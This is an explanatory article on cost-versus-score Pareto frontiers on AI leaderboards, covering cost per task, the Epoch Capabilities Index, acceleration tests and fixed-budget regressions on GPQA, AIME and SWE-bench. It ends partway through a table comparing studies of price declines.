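# Cost-versus-score Pareto frontiers on AI leaderboards

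## What a cost-score frontier is and how leaderboards draw it

A cost-score frontier, or Pareto frontier, is the set of AI systems that no other system beats on both cost and score at a given date. On a chart with dollars along the bottom and scores up the side, these systems form a line that rises with cost up to the best score anyone has reached. The line moves as companies release models and cut prices. Its movement since 2023 helps show whether AI progress has sped up at every price or only for those who spend the most, which a list of top scores cannot show.

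The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems on one or more benchmarks. Almost all of these systems are language models, which read and write text in small pieces called tokens. The token price is what a provider charges per million tokens, usually with a much higher rate for writing than for reading. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices, explains in its *Benchmarking Methodology* that models split text differently and that providers generally bill in their own model's tokens. So the same token price may not buy the same amount of text from two different models.

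Many current models work through a problem in reasoning tokens, which the user often never sees, before they answer. The reasoning effort setting controls how many of these tokens a model writes, but not the price per token. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), for example, lists a single rate for all effort settings of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. One model can therefore appear at several points on a chart, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects the points that belong to the same model. The last increases in effort tend to add little to the score. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) found that moving GPT-5.5 from "high" to "xhigh" effort added 0.3 percentage points on one hard science test and 1.3 on another.

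The harness is the software that gives a model its task, stores its notes and passes on its actions. It affects cost because it limits how many turns the model can take and determines how much earlier text the model rereads at each turn. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, for example, an agent gets up to 500 turns on one test of office work and 50 on another. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that changing the harness could drastically alter both cost and accuracy. A point on one of these charts therefore represents a combination of model, effort setting and harness.

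### Domination

A system is dominated if another system scores at least as well for no more money, and either scores higher or costs less. The frontier is the set of systems that are not dominated.

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) provides a small example, with results from July 2026 for three models on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American school mathematics competition. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra got 28 of 30 right (93.3%) at an average of 2.3 cents a call. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, with effort set to high, got 92.7% right over five tries at each problem, at 8.0 cents. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got all 30 right at 21.6 cents. Terra dominates Sonnet 5 because it scored higher for less money. Fable 5 costs about nine times as much as Terra but scores higher, so both are on the frontier.

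Sonnet 5's exclusion from the frontier is uncertain. With only 30 problems, the 95% confidence interval for Terra's accuracy runs from 78% to 99%, and a slightly different exam could easily have put Sonnet 5 ahead of Terra and back on the frontier. The cost gap between them is much larger than the noise. Leaderboard results commonly show clearly which of two systems is cheaper but not which is better, so whether a system is on the frontier often depends on a score difference of a point or less.

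Most systems are not on the frontier. On a typical benchmark in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, fewer than a third of the tested models were on it, and the most expensive run was on it in only one of the nine benchmarks. The record holder, meaning the model with the highest score regardless of price, is always the frontier's rightmost point (if two tie, the cheaper one is).

### Step lines, hulls and logarithmic axes

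A step line runs flat from each frontier system until it reaches the next, then jumps to that system's score. Its height at $5 is the score of the best system that costs $5 or less. A convex hull instead joins systems with straight segments and drops any system that falls below a segment. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* plots hulls because a buyer can mix systems. If a buyer sends a random 30% of tasks to agent A and the other 70% to agent B, the average cost and average score give a point on the straight line between the two agents.

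The choice changes which systems count. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, priced 13 set-ups on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-4, asked once per problem, scored 89.6% for $1.93 over the whole set. Nothing cheaper did as well, so it belongs on a step line. Two simple strategies sat on either side of it:

- "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to dearer ones whenever the code fails the example tests. It scored 85.0% for $0.27.
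- "Warming" asks GPT-4 up to five times, with more randomness in the later tries. It scored 93.2% for $2.45.

Using warming on about three-quarters of the problems and escalation on the rest would score roughly 91.2% for $1.93, the same cost as plain GPT-4. Plain GPT-4 is therefore below the hull, even though no single set-up dominates it.

A step line is the more cautious choice because it assumes nothing about mixing, though it has large jumps when there are few systems. Splitting tasks evenly between a system that costs $0.10 per task and one that costs $10 gives an average cost of $5.05. On the usual logarithmic axis, the midpoint between them is $1, so a straight line connecting them would overstate the score that mixing can achieve at a given cost.

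The main reason to use a logarithmic cost axis is that costs vary so widely. The HumanEval set-ups ranged from $0.05 to $134.50, and on an ordinary axis nearly all of them would bunch up against the left edge. On a logarithmic axis, each equal distance to the right multiplies the cost by the same factor. Scores also tend to rise in a nearly straight line on such a chart, at least through the middle of the range.

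That straight line makes the systems on it look better than they are. As Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out, cost has to grow exponentially to keep the score rising at a constant rate. Running a model repeatedly and keeping its best answer, a very crude method, produces much the same picture between roughly 20% and 80%. A rising line at one date is therefore weak evidence of progress, which would appear as a shift in the line between dates.

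### Cost per task

The horizontal axis should show what a system spent on the tasks, and the token price alone does not give this. The usual calculation, with prices in dollars per million tokens and sums taken over the whole benchmark, is:

**cost per task = [(uncached input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price] ÷ 1,000,000 ÷ number of tasks**

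Cached tokens are text that the provider has recently processed for the same user and bills at a discount. Providers bill reasoning tokens at the output price. Many already include them in the output count they report, in which case adding them separately would count them twice.

*Think or Remember* (2026) used prices per million tokens of $0.40 for input, $0.08 for cached input and $1.60 for output. At those prices, a task with 100,000 input tokens, 80,000 of them cached, and 5,000 output tokens costs 2.24 cents: 0.80 for uncached input, 0.64 for cached input and 0.80 for output. Without the cache discount, it would cost 4.8 cents. The discount matters most for agents that use tools, because their harness sends the earlier conversation back to the model at every turn. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), a study of research-level physics problems, both input and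 cached input rose significantly when the models had tools. Leaderboards calculate cost in slightly different ways. Artificial Analysis (2026), which added cost per task to its main index in June, averages over several benchmarks.

A model with a lower token price can easily come out dearer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, gave the same AIME problem to GPT-5.2 and to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and both got it right:

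| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Output price per million tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Reasoning tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Answer tokens | 562 | 586 |
| Cost of output | 1.4 cents | 3.7 cents |

The answers were almost the same length, but Gemini 3 Flash used about 25 times as many reasoning tokens, which more than offset an output price less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's. Over all nine benchmarks in the study, it cost $643, compared with $527 for GPT-5.2. The model with the lower listed price cost more in 55 of 252 comparisons. A revised version of the study, which Moon cites, covers 336 comparisons and puts the share at about one in three. Any chart with token price on its horizontal axis will therefore put a fair number of systems in the wrong order of actual cost.

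Cost per task also has weaknesses. It is an average, and a few calls with long reasoning can raise it substantially. In Moon's test of Sonnet 5 at high effort, the median call cost 4.2 cents, the mean was 8.0 cents, and the most expensive call cost 58.7 cents. Default effort settings differ between models too. When a request doesn't specify effort, GPT-5.6 uses medium and Fable 5 uses high, so a leaderboard that runs every model at its default compares one company's medium with another's high.

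### Three ways the line can move

Between two dates, a frontier can change in three ways, often in several of them at once.

- **A higher fixed-budget score.** Pick a cost and look up. The fixed-budget score is the best score available at a date for no more than that cost.
- **A lower fixed-score price.** Pick a score and look left. The fixed-score price is the lowest cost at a date of reaching that score.
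- **An extension at the expensive end.** A new system sets a record at a cost per task that nobody had paid before. The line grows to the right, and a buyer with a smaller budget gets nothing from it.

The third kind explains how a given ability can become much cheaper while the best model becomes more expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) gives the arithmetic. If inference (running a trained model) becomes ten times cheaper, but the next percentage point of score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. ARC Prize shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so its chart would not show an extension beyond that amount.

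The way a frontier shifts also matters. If every system became three times cheaper, the whole line would move left by the same distance on a logarithmic cost axis. Forethought's essay rates this as a modest advance, since the cost of each further point still grows exponentially, and gives more weight to a steeper slope or a higher ceiling. Those two changes are worth most to people with money to spend, which is one reason to expect, before looking at any data, that the expensive end of a frontier might behave differently from the cheap end.

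Acceleration is a rise in the rate of improvement, so measuring it takes at least three dates, because two dates give only one rate. The table below shows the best score available at three budgets on an invented benchmark, at three dates a year apart. The last two columns repeat the yearly gains on the logit scale.

| Budget per task | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Year 1, logit | Year 2, logit |
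|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 40% | 60% | 70% | 20 points | 10 points | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| $1 | 60% | 72% | 82% | 12 points | 10 points | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| $10 | 75% | 80% | 92% | 5 points | 12 points | 0.29 | 1.06 |

Scores rise at every budget in both years. From the first year to the second, the gain in percentage points halves at $0.10, shrinks slightly at $1 and more than doubles at $10. Someone who followed only the record scores (75, 80, 92) would conclude that AI progress was speeding up, which is true only at the $10 budget.

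Percentage points are a doubtful unit for this, however, because a score cannot pass 100%. A system at 92% has only 8 points left to gain. The logit scale removes this ceiling by converting the score to the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the score as a fraction. A score of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 92% becomes 2.44. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, because the second step halves the remaining errors. Gundlach and colleagues use this scale in their regressions, partly because scores have a floor and a ceiling. Another reason is that earlier studies found that scores follow an S-shaped logistic curve as training compute grows, and the logit turns that curve into a straight line. Very close to 0% or 100%, the scale stretches differences so much that one or two questions can change the result substantially.

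On the logit scale, progress at $0.10 still slows clearly, and the pace at $10 now more than triples. The middle row changes from a slight slowdown to a slight speed-up, but "steady" is the fair description because a one-point difference would reverse the change. If the last score had been 81% instead of 82%, the second-year gain would have been 0.51, and the row would again show a slowdown. A finding of acceleration is trustworthy when it holds on both scales, as it does at $10.

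In the same table, the price of a 70% score falls tenfold each year, from $10 at the first date to $1 at the second and $0.10 at the third. The price of a 75% score stays at $10 for a year and then drops to $1. This apparent speed-up comes largely from having only three systems on the line at each date.

### The early case for reporting cost

The best-known early argument for putting cost on the chart is the paper that supplied the HumanEval figures above. In July 2024, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton noticed that agents could climb leaderboards just by calling a model more often, and that the papers behind the leading coding agents did not report running costs as a headline figure. One elaborate agent, LATS, cost $134.50 to score 88.0%, while the warming strategy scored higher for $2.45. They concluded that agent evaluations must control for cost even if the evaluator does not care about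 money, since accuracy gained by retrying is not evidence of a good design. Because prices change overnight and large firms enjoy economies of scale, they thought researchers comparing models scientifically may do better to count compute, though buyers want the dollar figure. They recommended publishing token counts as well, so that anyone could recalculate the cost at current prices. *New paper*, a summary on the group's blog, describes cost-accuracy curves as increasingly common among agent developers within two months of the group's first post on the subject. A year later, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* made the point more bluntly: "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science." Practice has been slower to change. *ParEvalLayer* (2026) cites a recent audit of agent benchmark papers in which many still gave too little detail about harnesses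 and inference cost for an outsider to interpret the scores.

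## The Epoch Capabilities Index: faster progress measured without a price

Much of the evidence that AI progress has sped up comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each of about 200 models. Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index, finds that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Models that do not reason before answering gained only 6 points a year. However, the index does not account for cost, and reasoning models write many more tokens per answer. The record therefore began to rise faster just as it became possible to spend far more on a single question.

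### How the index joins benchmarks

A single benchmark is informative for only a short time. Early models all score near zero, later ones all score near 100%, and the test can only tell models apart in between. To build a longer record, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks using a simplified form of item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is:

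**score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)**

The function σ reverses the logit, so the index is in effect a logit scale, stretched and shifted to fit the data for each benchmark. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If two benchmarks have a slope of 1 and difficulties of 2 and 6, a model with an ability of 3 should score 73% on the easier one and 5% on the harder one. If its ability rises to 4, its score should rise by 15 percentage points to 88% on the easier benchmark and by 7 points to 12% on the harder one.

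Ho and colleagues chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best predicted 1,324 scores from 179 models. Models with results on several tests link those tests on a common scale, so the researchers excluded any model with results on three or fewer. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, so only the differences between them are meaningful. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

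Full item response theory works from individual questions, but the index uses average scores because only averages are published for many benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two would therefore double its weight. A single number also hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical model leaves out speed and price.

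### Fitting a straight line and a bent one

A straight line through the record scores is defined by two numbers, a starting level and a slope. A line with one bend takes four, because it adds a second slope and the date of the bend. The bent line will always fit at least as well, so it should be chosen only if it fits well enough to justify the extra numbers. Two standard measures, AIC and BIC, test this by adding a penalty for each number to a measure of how poorly the line fits. The line with the lower total is preferred.

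Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applied this test to the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best-fitting bend was at 8 April 2024, where the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The bent line had a lower AIC than the straight line (43.6 against 48.8) and a lower BIC (47.0 against 50.4). When Epoch resampled the data, the bent line had the lower AIC about 90% of the time and the lower BIC about 80% of the time. The evidence for a bend is fairly good, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

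Ho and colleagues ran a simpler bend test, which uses only the ratio of the two slopes, on artificial data with no acceleration. On average, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, which is some reason for caution about the method. They recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations, alongside other evidence.

The date of the bend is also odd, because its 90% interval ends in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning models came out. This is probably because the method forces the two segments to meet. Epoch's current estimate drops that requirement and fits separate lines to 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 record-setting non-reasoning models. The reasoning line starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when the other line is at about 132.6. The gap of almost five points equals roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. If both lines are extended backwards,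 they cross in about February 2024. A method that makes them meet would therefore put the bend well before September even if the whole change came with o1.

### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) extended the test to four measures:

- the ECI itself
- the time horizon from METR, an independent AI evaluator, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, put on a logarithmic scale
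- an index of several mathematics benchmarks, built from individual questions
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning programming tasks

Epoch fitted eight curves to each. They ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, and included the bent line and the pair of separate lines. To compare the curves, Epoch fitted each one to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits past data closely but predicts badly. Epoch also repeated the comparison on four versions of the data, including one that smoothed out the effect of more frequent releases, and the broad conclusions held.

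Progress on the first three measures sped up. The pair of separate lines performed best across them, showing a one-time jump and then a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data do not show whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. This exception matters for cost because WeirdML is the closest of the four to a test under a budget, though only loosely. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but the model can use any number of tokens to think within an attempt. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such restricted conditions. It also notes that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which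 makes a change in slope hard to detect.

Epoch also warns against generalising from the other three. They concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. That makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

### The pace in late 2026

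Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, still puts progress at 14 points a year. That figure uses September data, in which Claude Fable 5 had held the record since June with a score of 162.5. This was two points below the trend line's mid-August value of 164.5, a gap within the normal scatter.

Globaia, a site that charts the index, then shows a large jump, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November, above the roughly 168 expected from Epoch's September trend line. Some of that gap may be an artifact, because Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive. The original GPT-4, for example, is at 122 on Globaia's chart but 126 in the September data.

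The strongest recent claim of acceleration, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers one company and draws on its internal data. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

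The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Globaia, scores on it rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period mostly comes after the 2024 acceleration, so this would be a second acceleration.

Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. That figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or too low if the rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Models also score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

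Unreleased models also contribute to the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos, with no change of pace before or after. Adding newer internal models makes that reading hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But nobody outside Anthropic can buy these unreleased models, so they don't belong on a cost-score frontier.

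METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. But training compute is part of the cost of making a model, and a buyer's cost per task depends on the cost of running the model.

### Better models or more spending

The record can rise because models get better at a given cost or because the frontier extends at its expensive end. As an approximation:

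**yearly gain in the record = yearly gain at a fixed budget + (points gained per tenfold rise in cost × number of tenfold rises in the record holder's cost per year)**

Suppose progress at a fixed budget held steady at 6 points a year, and each tenfold rise in cost added another 5 points. For spending alone to raise the record's pace to 14 points a year, the record holder's cost would have to grow about 40-fold a year. From o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, that would amount to a 600-fold increase, which is hard to believe. But if a tenfold rise added 10 points, cost would only have to grow about sixfold a year. Whether spending could explain the faster pace therefore depends heavily on how steep the frontier is, which the index does not measure. Reasoning may also have made the frontier steeper by providing a useful way to spend more, in which case the effects of reasoning and spending are difficult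 to separate.

Epoch's data contain some hints about cost. The index tends to use expensive settings. For example, Epoch AI's earlier list has GPT-5.2 at "xhigh" effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an allowance of 64,000 thinking tokens. Five of the 13 reasoning models on the current record line are OpenAI's Pro versions, which do more computation per answer than the standard models and cost more.

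| Standard model | ECI | Pro version | ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.06 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.31 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.49 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 2.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.67 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 3.04 |

The advantage of paying for Pro appears to have grown, though most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points either way. But this advantage explains little of the acceleration. Without the Pro versions, a line through the remaining record holders still rises by about 13 points a year.

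That line does not hold the budget fixed either, since it ends with Claude Fable 5, which cost nine times as much per call as GPT-5.6 Terra in Moon's mathematics test. But Terra, released in July 2026, has an ECI of 158.9, slightly above the record that GPT-5.4 Pro had set four months earlier. If cheaper models follow the record that closely, much of the progress is becoming available on smaller budgets.

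### Running the bend test at a fixed budget

The same test would work on fixed-budget scores, with one series for each budget:

1. Record a score and a cost per task for every model at every effort setting.
2. Choose several budgets, and track the fixed-budget score on the index for each one over time.
3. Fit a straight line and a bent line to each series, and compare them by AIC and BIC or by their forecasts.
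4. Compare the change in slope across budgets, with intervals from resampling.

Epoch AI's September table has release dates and scores for cheap models as well as record holders, but no prices, and only one score per model. Product names are a poor substitute for prices. Google's Flash models, its faster and cheaper line, rose from 122.5 in May 2024 to 157.1 in August 2026, almost 16 points a year. But a company can charge more for a new version under the same name, and that version may generate more tokens per task. The test needs token counts from each run and a dated history of prices, because a price cut can bring an old model within a budget long after its release.

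Measuring progress at a fixed budget also requires a common set of tasks. A dollar pays for a lot of reasoning on a multiple-choice question but perhaps only a few steps of a long programming job, so "$1 per task" means little across 38 different benchmarks. Every model would have to run the same tasks, including the models from 2023 and early 2024 that set the baseline. Each budget would also have fewer record-setting models than the 17 behind Epoch's earlier bend, and testing several budgets would make a false bend more likely. Ho and colleagues' rule has a 38% false-alarm rate, so applying it to three independent series with no acceleration would produce at least one false bend about three times in four.

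Working with one benchmark at a time avoids the need for a common basket. Researchers have already done this for a few benchmarks, matching scores with costs and running regressions that control for price.

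## GPQA Diamond, AIME and SWE-bench Verified: scores under a price cap

Gundlach and colleagues have come closest to a fixed-budget test. In November 2025 they estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score was falling on three benchmarks, and in a March 2026 revision they estimated how fast scores rise when cost stays the same. Holding cost fixed roughly halves the yearly gain on GPQA Diamond, a science test, but makes much less difference on AIME, which covers mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified, which covers programming.

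### Three tests and a price history

GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The mathematics test is OTIS Mock AIME 2024–2025, a set of practice papers for the AIME competition. In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a real problem report from an open-source Python project and has to change the code so that a set of tests passes.

Epoch AI publishes scores on all three benchmarks, along with the number of tokens each run used. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied those token counts by the prices at the time, which they took from Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis' pages from April 2024 to October 2025. Where several companies hosted a model, they used the lowest price. This gives the cost of one full pass through a benchmark, rather than a cost per task. The median system on the GPQA frontier cost 8 cents a pass, or 0.04 cents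 a question, while some SWE-bench runs cost thousands of dollars.

Some of their choices affect the results. When a model's price changed, they entered it again as a new data point, so the 138 GPQA points come from only 93 models. They dropped price rises because these usually meant that a cheap host had stopped serving an old model. That reason is sensible, but keeping only the cuts tends to make prices look as if they fell faster. For SWE-bench, where cached tokens make up much of the bill, they had no price history for caching and used current rates throughout.

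The main sample consists of the models that were on the frontier when they appeared, including those that later models overtook. It has 53 points for GPQA, 42 for AIME and 13 for SWE-bench.

### What a fixed score costs

The first regression predicts the cost of a run from its score and its date:

**log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error**

β₀ sets the starting level, and β₁ is how much more a higher score costs at any one date. The coefficient of interest, β₂, is the yearly change in log cost for a given score. The published results are consistent with each other only if the logarithm is base 10, so a β₂ of −1 would mean the price of a given score falls tenfold a year. The estimate for GPQA is about −0.73, a 5.3-fold fall each year.

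| Benchmark | Frontier points | Yearly fall in fixed-score price | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

A factor below 1 means the price rose, so the SWE-bench interval ranges from a rise of nearly half to a 32-fold fall and is consistent with no change. Prices clearly fell for GPQA and AIME, but their intervals overlap too much to establish that mathematics got cheaper faster than science.

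Prices fall more slowly when the regression includes every model. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to companies building many models for speed or for other abilities. Restricting the sample to frontier models probably contributes too. A later model enters that sample only if it improves on what was already available, so the frontier would advance for a while even if models showed no upward trend, because a larger set of models is more likely to include an unusually good one. Buyers benefit from that advance, but it isn't a sign of better technology.

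They also split GPQA into score bands and ran the regression within each, using only the cheapest systems at each date. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. The line fits badly between 40% and 60%, where the price dropped suddenly, which they suspect was due to competition between companies.

Prices may fall fastest soon after a score becomes possible, whether the score is high or low. That could explain why high scores got cheaper faster here, since models reached them more recently. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, Cottier, Snodin and colleagues at Epoch AI (2025) tracked the token price of matching GPT-4's 33% on GPQA. That price fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.50 a year later, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku. So the price of a low score had already fallen 75-fold before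 the archived prices begin. Models first reached the top band during the archived period, at launch prices, so the data include its steep early fall.

The cost of running the top-scoring model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year on the three benchmarks, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. The average cost of a run, regardless of score, rose on GPQA and stayed roughly flat on SWE-bench. Gundlach and colleagues worry that if this continues, only users with large budgets will have access to the best models, which many consumers can use today.

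### What a fixed budget buys

The second regression has the score on the left and cost on the right:

**logit(score) = γ₀ + γ₁ × time + γ₂ × log(cost) + error**

Here γ₁ is the yearly gain, in logits, at a fixed cost. The price coefficient γ₂ is the gain associated with a tenfold rise in cost at a fixed date. Leaving out the cost term gives the ordinary trend, which ignores what each score cost. The table shows results with and without the cost term for the frontier systems and for the much smaller group of record holders.

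| Benchmark and sample | Points | Yearly gain, cost ignored | Yearly gain, cost fixed | Gain per tenfold rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, frontier | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| GPQA, record holders | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| AIME, frontier | 42 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| AIME, record holders | 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | −1.5 |
| SWE-bench, frontier | 13 | 1.1 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench, record holders | 5 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.30 |

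On GPQA, frontier systems gain 1.30 logits per year, or 0.68 with cost held fixed. The difference is larger than either estimate's standard error (0.22 and 0.055, respectively). A system that starts at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. The corresponding scores are 93% and 90% on AIME, and 75% and 71% on SWE-bench.

The AIME trend changes little, even though a tenfold rise in cost goes with a gain of 1.5 logits there, more than twice the gain on GPQA. The GPQA trend shrinks much more because the later systems on its frontier were far more expensive than the earlier ones. In a regression of this kind, the drop in the time coefficient equals the price coefficient multiplied by the yearly rise in log cost across the sample. On GPQA, that yearly rise is (1.30 − 0.68) ÷ 0.57, or about 1.1 powers of ten, so the typical system in the sample became about 12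 times as expensive each year. The same calculation gives only about a twofold yearly rise on AIME and SWE-bench.

That affects how to read the fall from 1.30 to 0.68. The 1.30 is the pace at which the average system joining the frontier improved, as the sample moved from very cheap models towards more expensive ones. The record itself rose by 1.00 logits a year. Comparing 1.00 with 0.68 is a better way to tell whether big spenders saw faster progress. Starting from a score of 50%, a year at those rates would lead to 73% and 66%. Gundlach and colleagues also make this comparison, and put the record's pace on GPQA 48% above the fixed-cost pace. The gaps on SWE-bench and AIME are 12% and 14%, which are well within the noise.

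Rising spending is enough to account for the GPQA gap. If a tenfold rise in cost adds 0.57 logits, the record holder's cost would have to grow about 3.6-fold a year to produce the gap of 0.32 logits a year. That is near the bottom of the 3- to 18-fold range measured across the three benchmarks. By this estimate, about a third of the record's progress on GPQA accompanied higher spending, and the other two-thirds would have been possible at a constant cost.

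They also plotted the best score available under a series of price caps, without using a regression. On GPQA, the capped lines rose more slowly than the uncapped one and then flattened. On AIME and SWE-bench, the caps made only a modest difference. At one point, a 10-cent AIME run could match the score that $1 had bought three months earlier. This must have been a single episode, because a tenfold price fall every three months would be a 10,000-fold fall in a year.

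The score bands are consistent with the slow progress under GPQA price caps. Where the price of a low score falls only 1.7-fold a year, the low-price end of the frontier barely moves toward lower prices, and buyers with a low price cap gain little. At 0.57 logits per tenfold change in price, a 1.7-fold annual fall is worth about 0.13 logits a year and a 31-fold fall about 0.85. These figures are rough because they assume that the frontier is equally steep everywhere, but both the score bands and the price caps show that the GPQA frontier improved mostly at its upper end.

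### How much weight the GPQA result can bear

Regressions on the record holders alone do not confirm that spending contributed to their scores. Among the seven on GPQA, the price coefficient is −0.02, and the yearly gain is 1.00 whether or not the regression includes price. Record holders that cost more than the trend for their date did not score higher than expected for that date. This is weak evidence against an effect of spending, because time alone explains 97% of the variation in the seven scores and leaves almost nothing for cost to explain. On AIME, the price coefficient is −1.5, which would mean that spending more lowers the score, but that estimate is unreliable because the regression estimates three numbers from only five record holders.

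The larger samples also contain less information than their size suggests, because a model whose price changed appears more than once with the same score. The 53 GPQA points are therefore not independent, but the usual formulas for standard errors treat them as if they were, unless the analyst corrects for repeated models. The real uncertainty is probably wider than the published figures.

The two regressions also give different rates of price decline. Rearranging the second gives the yearly fall in cost at a fixed score as 10 to the power γ₁ ÷ γ₂. This is about 16-fold for GPQA, compared with 5.3-fold from the first regression. For AIME it is roughly 30-fold instead of 12-fold, and for SWE-bench roughly 17-fold instead of 4.7-fold. The first regression treats all the scatter as variation in cost, and the second treats it all as variation in score. If both cost and score are noisy, the true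 rate lies somewhere between. The headline range of 5- to 10-fold a year from Gundlach and colleagues may therefore be somewhat low.

Contamination would have the opposite effect. If newer models have seen a public benchmark's questions during training, their scores rise without any rise in ability, and the price of matching an older model's ability appears to fall faster than it does. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tested nine widely used benchmarks for signs that different questions were unusually easy for models of different ages. Six showed a pattern consistent with contamination. Dropping those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it reduced the estimated yearly price fall by more than half under two of three statistical treatments. A regression on logit scores depends on the distances between models' scores as well as their order, so contamination could bias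 the GPQA and AIME results in the same way.

The main limitation in judging acceleration is that each regression fits a straight line over time. Its single time coefficient gives only the average pace over about a year and a half, so it can't show whether progress at a fixed cost was speeding up, steady or slowing down. The capped GPQA chart suggests that the average fixed-cost gain of 0.68 logits a year hides a change in pace, because the line in the chart rose and then went flat. Progress on small budgets may have slowed during the period, though the line would also flatten if Epoch tested few new cheap models towards the end.

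### Why estimates of the price fall differ

Several groups have measured the price of reaching a fixed score in other ways, and their estimates of how fast it falls range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. Most of the differences come from what each group priced and which models it included.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Cottier and colleagues | Tokens, for models that do not reason | Mainly 2023 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 |
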